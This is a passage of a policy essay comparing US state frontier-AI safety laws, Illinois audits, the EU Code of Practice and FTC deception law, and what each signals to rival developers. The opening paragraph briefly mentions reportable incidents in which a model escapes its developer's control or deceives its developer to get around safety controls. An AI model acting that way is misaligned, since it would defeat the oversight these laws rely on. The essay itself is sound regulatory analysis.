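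The incident reports may miss much of what rivals worry about. Under the state laws, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it leads to death or injury, or causes a disaster that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the most widely discussed incident of 2026, injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if the deception clause applied.

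The confidential summaries cover internal use, where a developer could build a secret lead. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Regulators could then compare what a developer told each state, but its competitors still could not see the reports.

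### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had considered a version of SB 53 that would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law omits them.

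From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

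The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit must describe and explain any material departure from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. A rival could therefore learn that a developer had promised a test and skipped it, which few voluntary system cards would reveal.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety practices to demonstrating that they work, which slightly overstates the change. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised even if the tests were poor, and the legal standard is only that the developer has "substantially complied".

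The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. It is unclear whether the rule on financial interests would exclude a firm such as Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic and runs a joint business group with it. If the rule covers only ownership, a rival would have to check what other business each auditor does with the developer before relying on the audit report.

### Meta and xAI face an optional code

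The EU has supplemented its binding AI Act with a voluntary code. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, or it can refuse and show compliance some other way. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The public gets summaries only if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

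OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

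Meta and xAI must still obey the Act, including its duty to test. A rival can infer from their decisions on the code how each company weighed its terms against easier dealings with the regulator. xAI's partial signature is more informative than Meta's refusal because it separates the company's attitude to safety rules from its attitude to copyright. Meta's refusal could reflect an objection to any of the three chapters, or a legal strategy of promising no more than the Act requires.

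The Future of Life Institute's 2026 scores offer a rough check on these inferences. Of the six developers in its index whose choices appear above, the four that signed the full code averaged 1.82 out of 4.3. Meta, which refused to sign, scored 1.32, about twice the 0.65 of xAI, which signed the safety chapter. Mistral signed the full code and scored 0.33. Six companies are too few to prove much about the code, but a rival that treated a signature as evidence of careful practice would have ranked Meta below both xAI and Mistral.

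Mistral has not published a safety framework, but the code allowed it to give one to the AI Office without publishing it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the lack of publication whether the company kept its commitment.

Most developers had good reason to sign the code whatever their intentions, because the Act already bound them and the code added relatively little. Refusals were rarer, but Meta's suggests that refusing may reveal more about a company's legal judgement than about its concern for safety.

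### A framework with a penalty behind it

SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework but lets each one write its own. The state can then fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework.

Suppose one developer writes that it will release no model until two outside groups have tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and another writes that it considers outside testing where appropriate. Both have addressed the required subject, but only the first has given the attorney general a specific promise to enforce. A rival can therefore learn something by comparing the two documents, even though the law required both. The first developer's promise is also more believable than the same words in a blog post, because breaking it could lead to a lawsuit.

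The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less. Even a careful company can miss a deadline or misread its own policy, and its lawyers may prefer wording that no one can hold against it. A vague framework may therefore reflect legal caution rather than an intention to cut corners, which makes it weaker evidence of haste than it appears.

Mowshowitz alleges that Anthropic keeps a separate framework for SB 53, which suggests that rivals should compare a company's SB 53 framework with its voluntary policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be one that the company did not want the state to enforce. SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

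A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Competitors could therefore spend up to a month relying on a promise that no longer holds. Anthropic has made a stricter commitment to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. The legally required justification is still useful to rivals, because it creates a public record of why each company weakened or strengthened its rules.

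California's $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. If skipping a promised test brought a release forward and earned the company an extra $50 million, a fine for that one violation, even if it were certain, would take back only 2% of the gain. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size would be about $600 million. In California, the prospect of a public lawsuit, with internal documents as evidence, probably does more than the fine to deter a developer from breaking its word.

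Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, while California reserves civil penalties to its attorney general but lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. A competitor that spots a breach can complain to the state but cannot seek the penalty itself.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

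American law can penalize a company for a deceptive promise even if no AI law required the promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

If a developer told business customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then released one untested, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate and seek an order barring further deception, often for 20 years. Breaking the order could lead to heavy fines. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

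The remedy suits specific statements about present practice better than pledges about the distant future. A pledge such as "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" lets the company decide what is adequate. A developer that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, has not necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have meant the promise at the time. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom buy a chatbot without reading a safety framework.

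The commission also generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the commission's main way to recover money in court without first going through its own slower proceedings. A rival cannot sue under the FTC Act. If it has lost business, it can sometimes sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but a prediction about future safety work is seldom a false statement of fact.

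The commission also needs evidence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, complained to it that OpenAI was not providing enough information to show whether it was meeting its commitments, according to Miller (2024) in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*. Deception is hard to prove when a company discloses little, so compulsory disclosure could strengthen deception law by giving investigators a published risk assessment to compare with the company's advertising.

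SB 53 avoids some of these difficulties because the attorney general does not have to show that a misleading statement about catastrophic risk affected a customer, and can seek a penalty for the first violation. The state law therefore covers the kind of statement that rivals read most closely, even if ordinary buyers ignore it.

### What support for a law reveals

Companies also send a signal when they support or oppose such laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it.

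Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with its stated desire for common limits, but a company that cared only about its market position could have supported the same bill. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before SB 53 became law, so the law mostly required it to continue what it was doing, while competitors without a comparable policy had to write one.

It is plausible that large companies want to burden small ones when rules have fixed costs. An annual audit costing $2 million, for example, would take 0.4% of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million and 0.01% if it earned $20 billion. The state laws limit this effect by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the framework and audit requirements. In their present form, the laws burden the smaller leading companies more than start-ups, so support for them could be better explained by a desire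 to raise competitors' costs than by a desire to keep newcomers out.

The motives are easier to tell apart when a company must choose between versions of a law. A developer that mainly wants common limits should accept rules that would change its own conduct and not mind if small companies are exempt. A developer that wants to keep out newcomers would resist the exemption. One that wants a reputation for supporting regulation, but doesn't want the regulation, might endorse the principle and work to weaken the details. David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible-AI team who helped California legislators write AI bills, told Miller that technology companies do this behind the scenes.

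A developer also risks little by supporting a law when its support is unlikely to affect the outcome. If a law would cost a developer 10, and its endorsement raises the chance of passage by one percentage point, the expected cost of endorsing it is only 0.1. Almost any gain in reputation would justify that. A rival should pay more attention to companies whose support could decide a close vote, or that spend heavily to support a bill that would change how they work.

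Musk's record shows that support for one bill may predict little about a company's later conduct. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed, yet xAI later received one of the lower safety scores. xAI also sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, so a company could consistently oppose it while supporting rules on catastrophic risk.

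Trade associations make companies' positions harder to read. CCIA's members include Google and Meta, but an outsider cannot tell which members wanted a particular amendment. A developer can endorse safety in its own name while its association lobbies against a bill, and rivals have trouble proving that the developer supported the lobbying.

The same difficulty arises in the dispute over federal preemption, in which a national law would override state ones. The trade group CCIA wants a single national standard and estimates, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at a December debate that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption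 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

A developer's support for a federal standard reveals little until the text is known, because the standard could be stricter or weaker than state law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in place. A company that supported the first version but opposed the second would signal fairly clearly to rivals that it wanted to escape stricter state rules.

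Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won both houses in November, but that it was unclear what they would do about AI and that states might move faster.

### Why assured conduct may matter more than motives

A company deciding whether to slow down needs to predict what its rivals will do. Knowing their motives helps, but motives can change when a new chief executive takes over or there is more to gain. An enforced rule restrains even the companies that never wanted it, as in the earlier numerical example, and those are the companies that worry their rivals most.

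In SB 53's findings, California legislators acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. The Seoul pledge had the same weakness, and nobody could penalise signatories that missed its deadline. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a framework can be fined.

A law can also settle questions of definition, such as whether Google's "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as a release. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, whatever the developer calls it, and the release report is due by that day. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would have had difficulty claiming that exemption for a product open to millions of people.

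SB 53 likewise defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later training that builds on an earlier model, so a company could not avoid the duty merely by saying that a model like GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier. But outsiders could not check the calculation, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

When a rule covers several developers, being careful does not force one of them to fall behind the rest. This is why the developers in Gan's model would accept a delay that applied to all of them, but not one they had to take alone.

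This reasoning is a stronger argument for laws that require safe conduct than for the current state laws. A developer could publish an honest assessment that its new model was dangerous, release it anyway and still comply with SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release. The state laws mainly provide assurance that a developer follows its published policy, which is useful to a rival only if the policy contains substantial safety commitments.

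### Minimal compliance and ageing tests

Critics of mandates reasonably argue that a company required to cover ten subjects can write a paragraph on each and change nothing. Documenting known dangers may also take time that staff might have spent looking for new ones. Companies' published documents can then look alike even though the work behind them differs, and rivals may become more confident than they should be.

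Penalties can also discourage candour. California requires summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer can report less by assessing less. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses such risks, which limits the problem, but it does not have to say how often or how thoroughly. A voluntary evaluator with access to staff and internal tools might notice a danger that the company would never have included in a legal filing.

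Tests written into law would quickly become outdated. If a legislature had required in 2023 one of the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now pass, developers might still be running it just to comply. SB 53 avoids this by letting developers choose their own tests, but that makes their results hard to compare. A fixed standard that is too strict can also deter developers from taking worthwhile risks, consistent with the earlier finding on compulsory rules.

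The thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to train models with less computing power. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 calculations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below the state thresholds and barely above the European one. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

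A regulator may also lack the staff or the will to find breaches. New York has tried to address this by charging large developers for the cost of administering its law. It has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review frameworks, according to The Paypers. Rivals will get evidence that no developer selected if the centre publishes its evaluations, but if it reports only to the state, they will have to infer its findings from whether the state acts.

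These objections apply more to rules that consist of paperwork or fixed tests than to compulsory rules in general. A law could require outside evaluators to choose tests that developers had not seen and to publish whether each developer had met the standard. Rivals would get assurance about each other's conduct without learning exactly who was ahead, since that knowledge could make developers in a close race more reckless. It would be hard to find evaluators who understood the models well enough to set such tests and did not depend on the developers for income.
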